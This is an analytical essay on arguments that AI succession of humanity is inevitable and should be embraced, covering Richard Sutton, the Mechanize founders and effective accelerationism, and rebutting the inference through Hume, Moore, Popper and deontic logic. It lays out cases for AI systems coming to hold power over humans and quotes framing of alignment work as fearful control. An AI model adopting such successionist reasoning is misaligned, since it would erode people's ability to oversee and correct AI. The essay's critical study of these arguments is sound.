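# From "It Cannot Be Stopped" to "It Should Be Welcomed": Inevitability and the Endorsement of Human Replacement by AI

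## The argument and who makes it

Some AI researchers and company founders hold that AI will inevitably take humanity's place, or at least its work, and that people should therefore welcome the change. Replacement, or succession, means that AI systems take over from humans as the most powerful agents in the world, whether or not humans die out. Successionism is the view that this would be acceptable or good. One of many possible arguments for it starts from the inevitability premise, the prediction that replacement will happen whatever anyone now does, and concludes that people might as well embrace replacement. Many people dispute the premise, and even someone who accepts it can ask whether the conclusion follows.

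Richard Sutton argues from inevitability to endorsement in a single sentence. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward, and won the 2024 Turing Award for that work. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk he gave at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics on February 10, 2026, he suggests viewing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and adds "in which case it should be embraced", in a spirit of courage, pride and adventure.

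Sutton has offered versions of this argument since at least 2023, some of them blunter. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports that in Singapore in June 2025 he called AI the inevitable next step, without the qualifier "can be viewed as", and expected the outcome to be an "unalloyed good". He is also building the kind of AI he forecasts. In July 2026 he left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to found his own lab, which, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power.

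### Sutton's four steps

Sutton spelled out the reasoning behind the forecast in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence, which far exceeds it.
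4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Research produces the superintelligent agents, and they gain power through their intelligence. The lack of a common authority matters because only such an authority could stop the process. Sutton told Patel that all four steps seem "clear and sure to happen", and that September he presented the same four to an audience in Shanghai. In the account of that speech in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), the call to embrace AI comes directly after the four steps.

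Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Humanity plainly has no common authority today, but the argument requires this to stay true for as long as the process takes, and Sutton told the Singapore audience that superintelligent agents were several decades off. The weakest step is the claim that intelligence brings power. Sutton includes the word "inevitable" in the claim but doesn't argue for it, so he gives a listener who doubts that the most intelligent agents always prevail no reason to change their mind.

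All four steps are predictions, and Sutton presents them as such. He told Patel that the possible successions include good and bad outcomes. He treated how people should feel about succession as a further question, and he gave separate reasons for pride. Patel agreed with every step and with the conclusion but did not share Sutton's enthusiasm. He wanted to understand where AI was heading and, as far as possible, to change its course so that it went well for humans.

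Sutton's claim of inevitability also covers more than replacement. He describes succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", the latter being people whose abilities AI has extended. In the first case AI systems hold the power, while in the second it stays with people, or beings who began as people. It can be certain that one of these will happen without either being certain, so Sutton could be right about all four steps and AI systems might still never displace humans at the top. In 2023 he leaned further toward augmented humans. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports him telling a Toronto conference that people will inevitably augment themselves with technology, but only that AI agents *might* eventually claim their place as successors.

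### Mechanize on the automation of work

The founders of the startup Mechanize make a related argument about jobs that draws much more on history. Their company builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI systems. It declared its aim to be "the full automation of the economy" in a launch announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that such a company faces a false choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do them. They expect somebody to build the agents because the agents will be so much more useful, so a company can only decide whether to hasten that or wait while others do it. Their argument rests on a strong form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and human choices hardly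 alter it. The founders hold that physical limits and economic incentives settle roughly which technologies humanity develops and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain. People can put up barriers that slow the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

Part of their evidence is that inventors have repeatedly come up with the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues add a recent case, estimating that the computing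 power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone who could build a technology agrees not to, because nobody in these cases tried to hold back.

The founders also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had been isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They draw a parallel with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), which evolved separately but have much the same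 camera-like structure.

In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers the Aztec example with the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them to move loads, even where they had built broad paved causeways. The Greeks made a simple analog computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Cases like these weaken the claim about order, though they do not refute the idea that useful technologies turn up eventually. The Greek example also shows that a gap can last some fifteen centuries, which matters to the people who live during it.

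The rest of the founders' case consists of failed bans. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and its restrictions collapsed within five years. The founders also address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Americans nearly ended nuclear power at home, but coal, gas and dams could replace it. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning has stopped worldwide, but only for about one generation, and a cloning program would need many decades to give anyone an advantage. The founders are left with a narrower rule, that bans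 fail when a technology promises quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

The founders argue that AI falls under this rule because a machine can in principle do any task. They use room cleaning as an example. Even with a better vacuum, every room still needs a cleaner in it, but a thousand robots that clean unaided can clean a thousand rooms with no one there. They say that tools that assist people will be good enough for a while but will lose to machines that don't need the people, and that a country that declines to use those machines will fall behind the rest.

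Drago objects that nobody could prove this rule wrong. Whenever a society holds a technology back, the founders can reply that its advantages must not have been decisive. The worry is fair, but a historian could test the rule by rating the size and speed of a technology's advantage before checking whether the ban on it held. Barnett and colleagues have not done this. The few examples they chose make the rule plausible for AI but do not come close to proving it.

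Their essay is about the full automation of work, meaning that machines do virtually every job now done by people. This is a weaker claim than replacement, because people who no longer work could still own the machines, make the laws and decide what the machines are for, much as shareholders and pensioners live off work they do not do. The essay is easily misread as predicting human extinction, but the founders do not say that AI systems will end up in charge, let alone that humans will die out. Drago does think that full automation has "existential stakes", but that conclusion requires a further argument.

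Like Sutton's talk, the essay moves from calling an outcome inevitable to welcoming it. The founders argue that little can stop full automation, then write, "We should be glad." They also make a brief, separate case that automation is desirable. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, notes in a reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, that this case takes up about a paragraph and a half, while the essay argues at length that technology decides how societies turn out.

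### What "welcome" can mean

Words such as "welcome", "embrace" and "be glad" run together three responses that a person can have one at a time.

- **Acceptance** is ceasing to struggle against an outcome, or to be distressed by it, without judging it good.
- **Endorsement** is judging the outcome good and welcoming it.
- **Promotion** is acting to bring the outcome about, or to bring it about sooner.

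A tenant who learns that the city is going to tear down her building may stop writing letters of protest and start packing, which is acceptance. She may come to think that the park planned for the site is worth more than the apartments, which is endorsement. Or she may take a job with the demolition crew. None of these responses forces the next. People accept deaths that they would never call good. A tenant who loves the idea of the park can wait for it, since it is coming anyway. And she can take the demolition job while hating the plan, because it pays or because somebody else will do it if she doesn't.

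The old phrase "to make a virtue of necessity" is similarly ambiguous. According to Phrase Finder's *Make a virtue of necessity*, it can mean submitting with good grace to what one cannot avoid, or winning credit for seeming to choose it. Chaucer used it in the Knight's Tale, where a speaker says it is wise not to resist what no living creature can escape. Brewer's *Necessity* traces Latin versions back to Quintilian and St Jerome.

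Sutton moves between acceptance, endorsement and promotion. In Toronto in 2023 he urged people not to resist the rise of AI, which is a call for acceptance, and to celebrate its achievements, which is endorsement. The attitudes he listed at UCLA are just as mixed. They include courage, which people need when facing something frightening and which suits someone who merely accepts the outcome, and pride, which makes sense only toward something one thinks well of. He also promotes the outcome by working on the technology himself and arguing against those who would slow it. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a 2025 speech in Edmonton in which he characterized limits on computing power, letters calling for a pause, and efforts to align AI with people's goals as forms of central control driven by fear.

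The Mechanize founders skip acceptance almost entirely. Their essay goes from "We should be glad" straight to a recruiting line that invites software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this odd, since people who truly believed their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. But the founders are consistent on this point, because something that is sure to happen can still happen sooner with help.

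### How strong is "inevitable"?

Sutton and the Mechanize founders defend a weaker claim than the strongest form of inevitability, in which every detail is already settled, including which laboratory builds the machines, in which year, and what goals the machines will have. Barnett and colleagues say the course of civilization is fixed "to a first approximation", and they use the word "roughly" three times in the sentence that sums up their thesis.

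They and Sutton defend certainty about the kind of outcome but leave its timing and form open. Death is inevitable in the same sense, since everyone will die but hardly anyone knows when or of what. At a conference in July 2026, Sutton gave a 10 percent chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040, as reported in Chinese by Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. BetaKit had earlier reported his odds for something like artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, as one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. These are odds on when it will happen, so they are compatible with certainty that it will. The founders also leave the date open, since they grant that regulation can delay a technology even though it cannot prevent it.

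Other people who say "inevitable" may mean only that something is very likely. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find both meanings among people who expect AI to transform society, a broader prediction than replacement. "Strong" transformationalists, such as the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, treat the transformation as bound to happen. Vinge wrote in 1983 that one could be surer of the event than of how it would come about. "Weak" transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it probable if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. Bostrom expects both conditions to hold but does not claim that either is certain to.

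The gap between very likely and inevitable is more than a few percentage points. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the world's governments never agree to stop, in which case replacement is certain, and a 5 percent chance that they do agree, in which case it never happens. The overall probability of replacement is then

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95.$$

A forecaster would call that nearly certain. Yet replacement in this example is entirely preventable, because it depends on what the governments do. The inevitability premise requires that replacement have a probability of 1 under *every* course of action open to people. No forecast can establish that on its own, however high its probability, because it already includes a guess about how people will behave.

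Sutton's first step is such a guess. If his argument works, it shows that succession will happen "whatever anyone does" only in the sense that no single person, company or country can prevent it. It does not show that all of them together could not prevent it, but predicts that they won't cooperate to do so. The evidence from simultaneous invention has the same limit.

Scholars have long disputed whether the premise holds even in a modest form. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that science and technology studies has conclusively rejected technological determinism. Keller knows that the field uses "determinism" as a term of abuse but thinks the doctrine is obviously correct, at least in the sense that how a society produces things explains much of what that society is like. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute over AI to questions that technical expertise cannot settle,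 including how far ahead anyone can predict and whether technological growth will keep accelerating or level off. Forecasters have a poor record on the question of growth. Theodore Modis, a critic of the accelerationists who favors models in which growth levels off, projected in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

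AI has improved fast since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, which strengthens the case that researchers will reach superintelligence. That progress has less bearing on whether states could agree to hold back, or on who would end up with the power. Sutton was on the 2023 Toronto panel, where, according to Rifat, the speakers agreed that progress often looks inevitable and that individual decisions can still matter.

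For the sake of argument, this report accepts the premise at its middle strength, that replacement is certain but nobody yet knows when it will come or what form it will take. This concedes more than either party has argued for, since Sutton leaves room for augmented humans and the Mechanize founders speak only of work.

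## Why "unavoidable" does not entail "good"

Suppose, then, that replacement is certain. With everything else its defenders say left out, the argument for welcoming it has a single premise:

- **Premise:** AI systems will replace humanity whatever anyone now does.
- **Conclusion:** It is good that they will.

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. A single unavoidable thing that is not good is therefore enough to show that the inference from "unavoidable" to "good" is invalid. If a patient has a painful disease that will kill her whatever anyone now does, her death from it is unavoidable but not good.

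The inference looks even stranger if a laboratory later finds a cure. The patient would thank the researchers because the disease was bad all along, even when nobody could do anything about it. If the disease had been good because it was unavoidable, the cure would have removed what was good about it, and it would be hard to see why anyone should thank them.

Past disasters are further counterexamples. No one can now undo the Black Death, so it is as fixed as any event could be. If being fixed made events good, every plague and massacre would have become good once it was over.

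Unavoidable things can also be good. Nobody can stop tomorrow's sunrise, and most people are glad of it. So a critic who argues that replacement must be bad because nobody can stop it makes the same mistake as the enthusiast.

Sutton went from "inevitable" to "should be embraced" in a single sentence, and he may have left out a premise that he thought too obvious to state. The argument needs an evaluative premise that connects "it will happen" with "it is good". The simplest is "whatever is unavoidable is good", which makes the argument valid but is false, as the patient's disease shows. A better premise would have to mention something else about replacement, such as what the successors will be like. That would then be the reason to welcome replacement, and inevitability would add only that it is certain to happen.

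### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then switch to what ought to be the case without explaining the switch. Hume thought that because "ought" expresses something new, they should explain how it follows from statements that do not contain it.

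Philosophers now usually state this complaint as the rule that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The rule has trivial exceptions. For example, "replacement will happen" entails "either replacement will happen or replacement is good", because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. But nobody could use that conclusion as a reason to welcome replacement.

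One explanation of the gap appeals to motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), some later philosophers took from Hume the idea that a person who sincerely judges something good must have some motivation to pursue it. Believing a forecast requires no such motivation, and valid reasoning cannot derive it from premises that lack it. So Patel did not contradict himself when he accepted Sutton's forecast without sharing the enthusiasm.

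Hume's rule allows moral arguments to rely heavily on facts. The patient's prognosis matters a great deal to what her doctors should do, given that pain is bad and she would rather spend her last months at home. The rule requires only that someone state the values, so that others can examine them.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, made a narrower charge in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He used "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying "good" with some other property, such as being pleasant. Many people now use the phrase for any step from "is" to "ought", but this confuses Moore's point with Hume's, because a person can take that step without defining "good".

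Moore tests such definitions with the open-question argument. If "good" just meant "what prevails in the end", then "what prevails is good" would mean only that what prevails prevails, and "the invaders will prevail, but that isn't good" would be a contradiction. Yet the remark about the invaders makes sense. Once we know that something will prevail, we can still ask whether it is good, and the meaning of the word does not settle the answer.

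In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his book, Moore applied the test to the advice to live according to nature, setting aside the Stoics' version because it rests partly on metaphysics. He traced the advice to a vague belief that Nature decides what is good "just as she fixes and decides what shall exist". He replied that if this meant everything natural is equally good, ethics as people usually understand it would disappear, because its main purpose is to help them secure good things and avoid bad ones. A determinist who thinks that every event is inevitable, and that whatever is inevitable is good, would face the same result.

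So "natural" has to pick out only part of nature, and Moore considered two candidates. In section 27 he took it to mean "normal", as when people call health natural. But the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was far from normal, and it was still good. Moore was willing to agree that health is good, but he denied that a definition could establish this.

In section 28, Moore took "natural" to mean "necessary", in the sense of the minimum that creatures need to live, which is different from what nobody can prevent. He argued that we may excuse acts that are undesirable in themselves when they are necessary to preserve life, but that this is no reason to praise them. Nature limits what people can do and what means they have, he added, but "what the highest good is Nature cannot determine". At the end of *Naturalistic Ethics* he concluded that nobody could seriously suppose that the necessary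 is always good, or that it is the only good thing.

Both halves of that conclusion also hold for the unavoidable. The incurable disease shows that unavoidable things are not always good. They are not the only good things either, since people can choose whether to cure a child or study metaphysics (Moore's own example), and both can be good. Being unavoidable is an even weaker reason to praise something than being necessary in Moore's sense. Eating is a means to staying alive, which is usually worth something, whereas an unavoidable event need not be a means to anything.

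Philosophers still disagree about whether the open-question argument works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential objection from the 1970s, that two words can differ in meaning and still pick out the same property. "Water" does not mean "H₂O", and chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H₂O. Perhaps goodness is likewise identical to some natural property, although we could not learn which one from the meaning of "good". Some of Moore's defenders reply that goodness is not the kind of property anyone could make such a discovery about.

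The proposal about prevailing fails whichever side of that dispute is right. If goodness and unavoidability were the same property, everything unavoidable would be good, but the patient's disease is unavoidable and not good. A defender could insist that the disease is good in a special sense that means only "bound to happen". Calling replacement good in that sense repeats the forecast and gives nobody a reason to welcome it.

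Hume's objection applies to the bare inference from "unavoidable" to "good", whoever makes it and whatever they think "good" means. Moore's applies only to people who define "good" as what prevails, and neither Sutton nor the founders of Mechanize do this. If whatever prevails were good by definition, Sutton could not allow for bad successions, and the founders would not need their separate case for automation. So it would be unfair to accuse either of the naturalistic fallacy in Moore's sense. Rejecting Moore would not rescue the inference. Someone who thinks "good" means "pleasant" can move from facts to values, but they would need to know how much pleasure the successors will bring, which cannot be inferred from the successors' inevitability.

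### Popper on the morality of the future

A defender of replacement might say instead that it should be judged by the standards of the world to come, not those of present-day humans. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, attacked this idea during the Second World War. He was criticizing historicism, the belief that laws of history determine where society is going, and in particular the moral theory he thought Marx's historicism implied.

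In *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, Popper (1945) used the term moral positivism for the view that the only moral standards are the ones now in force, so that might is right. He argued that the historicist changes only the date, holding that "coming might is right", and he called this second view moral futurism. Neither theory allows moral criticism of the arrangements that set its standard, whether present or future. A moral futurist may accuse conservatives of cowardice for siding with those in power, but conservatives can make the same charge, since the futurist sides with those who will be in power later.

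Popper also noticed that the theory does not specify a date, which could be tomorrow, in a hundred years or in five hundred. Imagine a resident of Prague in 1938 who could foresee everything and wanted to adopt the morality that was going to win. Looking one year ahead, he would have become a Nazi, since German troops occupied the city in March 1939. Looking ten years ahead, he would have become a Communist, and looking fifty-one years ahead, a democrat. His forecasts would all have been correct, and they would have given him excellent reasons to hide his savings or leave the city, but he could not have used them to decide which of the three moralities to adopt.

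Calling replacement permanent does not avoid this difficulty, because probably no victory lasts forever. If the usual forecast in cosmology is right, the last stars will eventually burn out, and a futurist who wanted to side with the final outcome would have to side with a cold universe in which nothing thinks.

A better defense of moral futurism is that later generations may know more. If someone in 1750 had learned that nearly everyone would one day condemn slavery because they had thought harder about it, that would have been a reason to reconsider slavery. Such a prediction is evidence that a view is right when people come to hold the view by examining the arguments, but not when it prevails because its supporters gained power.

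Sutton's forecast is of the second kind, since its last step is that the most intelligent agents gain resources and power. Their approval of their own success would be about as weak as evidence that the outcome is good as a conqueror's approval of a conquest. It would be better evidence if great intelligence brought better moral judgment, but that claim needs its own defense. A view's victory is even weaker evidence in its favor when people adopt the view because they expect it to win. Popper warned that a prophecy can come true partly because people believe it.

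The underlying rule is again Hume's, that nobody can logically derive norms from facts. The philosopher Christoph Luetge lists it among the main theses of the ethics he has tried to reconstruct from Popper's scattered remarks. "This morality will prevail" is, if true, a fact about the future. Whether to adopt that morality is a moral question, which a person has to answer using standards he already has.

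Popper did not believe that anyone could make such forecasts. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he argued that new knowledge changes the course of events, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover later. But his case against moral futurism does not depend on this argument, so it still applies if we grant that replacement is certain. It also does not depend on his having read Marx fairly, which matters because *Politics and Morality in the Thought of Karl Popper* (2014) says his book grossly caricatures most of the thinkers it discusses.

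### A logic in which the inference is valid

In some versions of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a statement very like the bare inference is a theorem. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926. As Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) explain in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, it has the unintended consequence that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case. Almost all later logicians have found this unacceptable. In *Deontic logic*, Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971) attribute such failures to a confusion between two kinds of "if". In the first, "if A then B" means only that A is not in fact true while B is false. In the second, it means that A could not be true without B.

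The standard repair uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might go. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds. This blocks Mally's result, because the ideal worlds need not include the actual one. A murder that happens still ought not to have happened, because nobody commits it in the ideal worlds.

The inference comes back if we narrow the definition so that it counts only worlds that people can still reach. There is a sensible motive for doing so, since someone deciding what to do next has no use for ideals that are already out of reach. Let $H$ be the set of worlds still open, and let $\text{Best}(H)$ be the best of them. Then define:

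- $\square\varphi$ ("$\varphi$ is settled"): $\varphi$ is true in every world in $H$.
- $O\varphi$ ("it ought to be that $\varphi$"): $\varphi$ is true in every world in $\text{Best}(H)$.

The best open worlds are all open worlds, so $\text{Best}(H) \subseteq H$. Anything true throughout $H$ is therefore true throughout $\text{Best}(H)$, which gives

$$\square\varphi \rightarrow O\varphi.$$

If "ought" is defined as what happens in the best of the open worlds, then whatever is settled ought to happen. If replacement happens in every open world, it happens in the best ones, and so by this definition it ought to happen.

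An outcome can be unavoidable without being good. Suppose a dam above a village has cracked. On Monday engineers can still repair it, but by Tuesday the crack has spread too far. The values in the table are made up, and higher is better.

| World | What happens | Value | Open on Monday? | Open on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dam holds | 0 | Yes | No |
| B | The dam bursts after the villagers have left | −20 | Yes | Yes |
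| C | The dam bursts while the villagers are at home | −100 | Yes | Yes |

On Monday the best open world is A, so the dam ought to hold. On Tuesday the best open world is B, so the villagers ought to leave, which is good advice. But the dam bursts in B, so it also follows that the dam ought to burst. A burst dam is no better on Tuesday than it was on Monday, since B is still 20 points worse than A. The "ought" changed only because A is no longer open.

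The proof doesn't depend on whether $\varphi$ is good or bad. It also applies to the worst open worlds, because anything settled is true in every open world. If replacement is settled, it happens in the worst futures still available as well as the best. Anyone who counted its presence in the best futures as a point in its favor would also have to count its presence in the worst as a point against it.

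Logicians can remove the theorem by requiring a real alternative. On the amended definition, it ought to be that $\varphi$ only if $\varphi$ is true in all the best open worlds *and* false in at least one open world:

$$O^{*}\varphi = O\varphi \land \lnot\square\varphi.$$

Under the amended "ought", neither "the dam ought to burst" nor "the dam ought to hold" is true on Tuesday, because the dam bursts in every open world. "The villagers ought to leave" is still true, because they stay at home in one open world, C.

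Moral philosophers and logicians have proposed versions of this requirement. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) lists two of them, "no vacuous obligations" and "alternate possibilities". It also distinguishes the principle that an obligatory outcome must be possible from the stricter principle that the agent must be able to bring it about. For example, a lunar eclipse is possible, but no one has a duty to cause one because no one can.

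The requirement also fits what people use "ought" for. According to *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013), judging whether someone ought to do A requires knowing how desirable the worlds with and without A are, and how likely the person is to reach them. When every reachable world contains A, there is no reachable alternative to compare it with. A planner can keep using the original definition, since it leads to the right advice for the villagers, as long as nobody takes its "ought" as an endorsement.

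### When the duty to prevent lapses

Defenders of the inference have one good reply, which relies on a principle most people accept, that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if nobody can prevent replacement, nobody has a duty to prevent it. People who let it happen then do nothing wrong, and it may seem odd to condemn an outcome when no one is at fault for allowing it.

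The first part of this is right. It would be cruel to blame the patient's doctor for failing to cure an incurable disease. But the disease is just as bad when the doctor is blameless, because its badness depends on what it does to the patient, whereas blame depends on what a person did with the options available. Moore's remark about necessary acts has the same structure, since he allowed that necessity can excuse an act but denied that this was a reason to praise it.

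Something unavoidable can still be bad under quite different accounts of what "good" means. In 1903 Moore defined what we ought to do as whatever would produce the most good *possible*. Impossibility therefore limits our duties, but it doesn't change the goodness we use to rank the possibilities. Henry Sidgwick had earlier defined the good as what one ought to desire. On this definition, goodness would lapse if the "ought" did, but the "ought" applies to desire, and people can desire what they cannot have. A patient who cannot recover can still wish to be well, and has every reason to. Even the philosophers who tied value judgments to motivation required only that a person be moved to pursue the good *if that is possible*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Someone can therefore sincerely judge replacement bad and do nothing to stop it when nothing can be done.

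The excuse is also narrower than it looks. A tenant who gambles away the rent cannot pay on the first of the month, but the landlord can still blame him for gambling. Similarly, people who helped make an outcome unavoidable cannot excuse having done so by pointing out that it is now unavoidable. And if replacement is certain only because governments will never cooperate, each government can truthfully say that it could not have prevented replacement alone, even though together they could have.

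A defender could make the more modest claim that it is pointless to call something bad when nobody can change it. But then it is equally pointless to call it good, so the defender can no longer endorse replacement. The judgment also matters in practice, even when the event is unavoidable. Villagers who cannot stop a dam from bursting leave because the flood would kill people, and someone who had persuaded himself that the flood was good might not prepare to leave. Forecasts can also be wrong. Someone who thinks replacement would be bad has a strong reason to check again whether it is really inevitable, and much more reason than someone who welcomes it because it is inevitable.

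## Further premises that could fill the gap

Hardly anyone welcomes replacement only because it is unavoidable. Sutton also appeals to the history of the universe, parental pride and humanity's failings, and the founders of Mechanize appeal to wealth and medical cures. Any of these could supply the evaluative premise that inevitability alone does not provide.

Such a reason is just as good whether or not replacement is inevitable. If a button could safely and permanently prevent replacement, someone who expects AI successors to lead wonderful lives would still have a reason not to press it, while someone who welcomed replacement only because nobody could stop it would no longer have a reason to welcome it.

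### The direction of the universe

Sutton's broadest reason concerns the history of the universe, which he asked Patel to consider from the universe's point of view rather than a human one. He divides that history into four stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things now build designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, have children without knowing how a child's intelligence works. Designers who did know could change intelligence in new ways and at new speeds, and their machines could go on to design others. BetaKit reports Sutton's claim that creating such machines is part of humanity's role in the universe.

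Other prominent technologists hold similar views. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of them, quotes Google co-founder Larry Page calling digital life the "natural and desirable" next step in cosmic evolution. It also quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds grandeur in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe toward higher complexity.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its founders tried to derive the universe's direction from physics. Its best-known theorist, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes as Beff Jezos. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter can arrange itself to absorb energy and give it off as heat. Jezos infers that the universe favors whatever captures more free energy,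 meaning energy that can do useful work. Life does this better than rocks, intelligent life does it better still, and markets and civilizations do it on the largest scale. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" and has no particular allegiance to biological life. It also claims inevitability, and Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes its manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

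The physics does not support so large a conclusion. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, goes through England's derivation and finds no mistake in it, but argues that Jezos has misapplied it. England begins with a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. If a process passes an amount of entropy $\Delta S$ to its surroundings, then

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{backward})} = e^{\Delta S / k_B},$$

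where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Billiard balls that friction has brought to rest will practically never start up again and retrace their paths, because the cloth would have to give back all the heat it absorbed.

England extends this result to compare two states a system might end up in. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that his equation has four terms. Other things being equal, a state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system can more easily return from it to its starting state, if reaching it dissipates more energy on average, or if the amount dissipated varies less from one path to another. Jezos builds on the third term alone, and the other three can outweigh it. Mercury takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth does, yet it has no life. Its radius is only 0.38 times Earth's, but it gets between 4.6 and 10.6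 times as much sunlight per unit of area. The theory also covers only systems that receive usable energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole does not.

Even a correct prediction would leave the ethical question open. The same post points out that infants long died often of natural causes, and people did not accept this as right. A commenter on Jezos's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle and still have given her no reason to refuse treatment.

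Victorian philosophers had much the same argument about evolution. Herbert Spencer, the most widely read of those who tried to connect it with ethics, often used "more evolved" to mean "higher". Moore complained in *Naturalistic Ethics* that Spencer spent two chapters showing that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, then claimed to have shown that they have ethical sanction. Spencer had left out the step from "more evolved" to "better", and Darwin's theory cannot supply it, because "fittest" means only fittest to survive. Moore wrote that if the Earth gradually cooled, a species we think infinitely lower might outlive us, and natural selection would explain that outcome equally well.

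The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, had used the same example ten years earlier in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He suggested that in a colder climate the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so a thief follows nature as closely as a philanthropist does. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by fighting the struggle for existence, which he called the cosmic process, and not by imitating it.

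Moore also denied that evolution, in the sense of a rise from lower to higher, is a law. Natural selection is a law, because it states what will happen under given conditions. The rise from simple organisms to human beings happened once, because conditions on Earth were right for it. Under other conditions, the same law would make decline or human extinction inevitable. Moore thought people missed this because of a double confusion. They respect the rise because they think it is a law of nature, but they respect laws of nature only because they think something as admirable as the rise is one of them.

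Sutton's four stages can lead to the same confusion. They are also selective, since most matter in the universe never became part of anything alive, and someone who did not already value design would have no reason to rank it highest. Nobody can decide whether to press the button by looking at the universe's direction, because people are part of the universe, and if they pressed it, the universe would turn out to have been heading toward a future in which humans stay in charge.

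There are better ways to read both men. Moore allowed that a person can believe, without committing a fallacy, that evolution has in fact been progress, or that being more evolved reliably goes along with being better. Both views require an independent account of what is better, and Sutton offers the start of one. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. That understanding is plainly valuable, but people could gain it and still keep power for themselves, so it gives them a reason to be proud of the discovery and not of the replacement.

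Jezos values consciousness as well as energy. He says nobody needs to worry about "zombies", machines that are intelligent but feel nothing, because conscious machines would have an evolutionary advantage over them. If that were true, thermodynamic success would at least be a sign of consciousness, which is worth having. Jezos gives no evidence for this advantage beyond suggesting that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. Without the advantage, the civilization that captures the most energy could be one in which nobody experiences anything.

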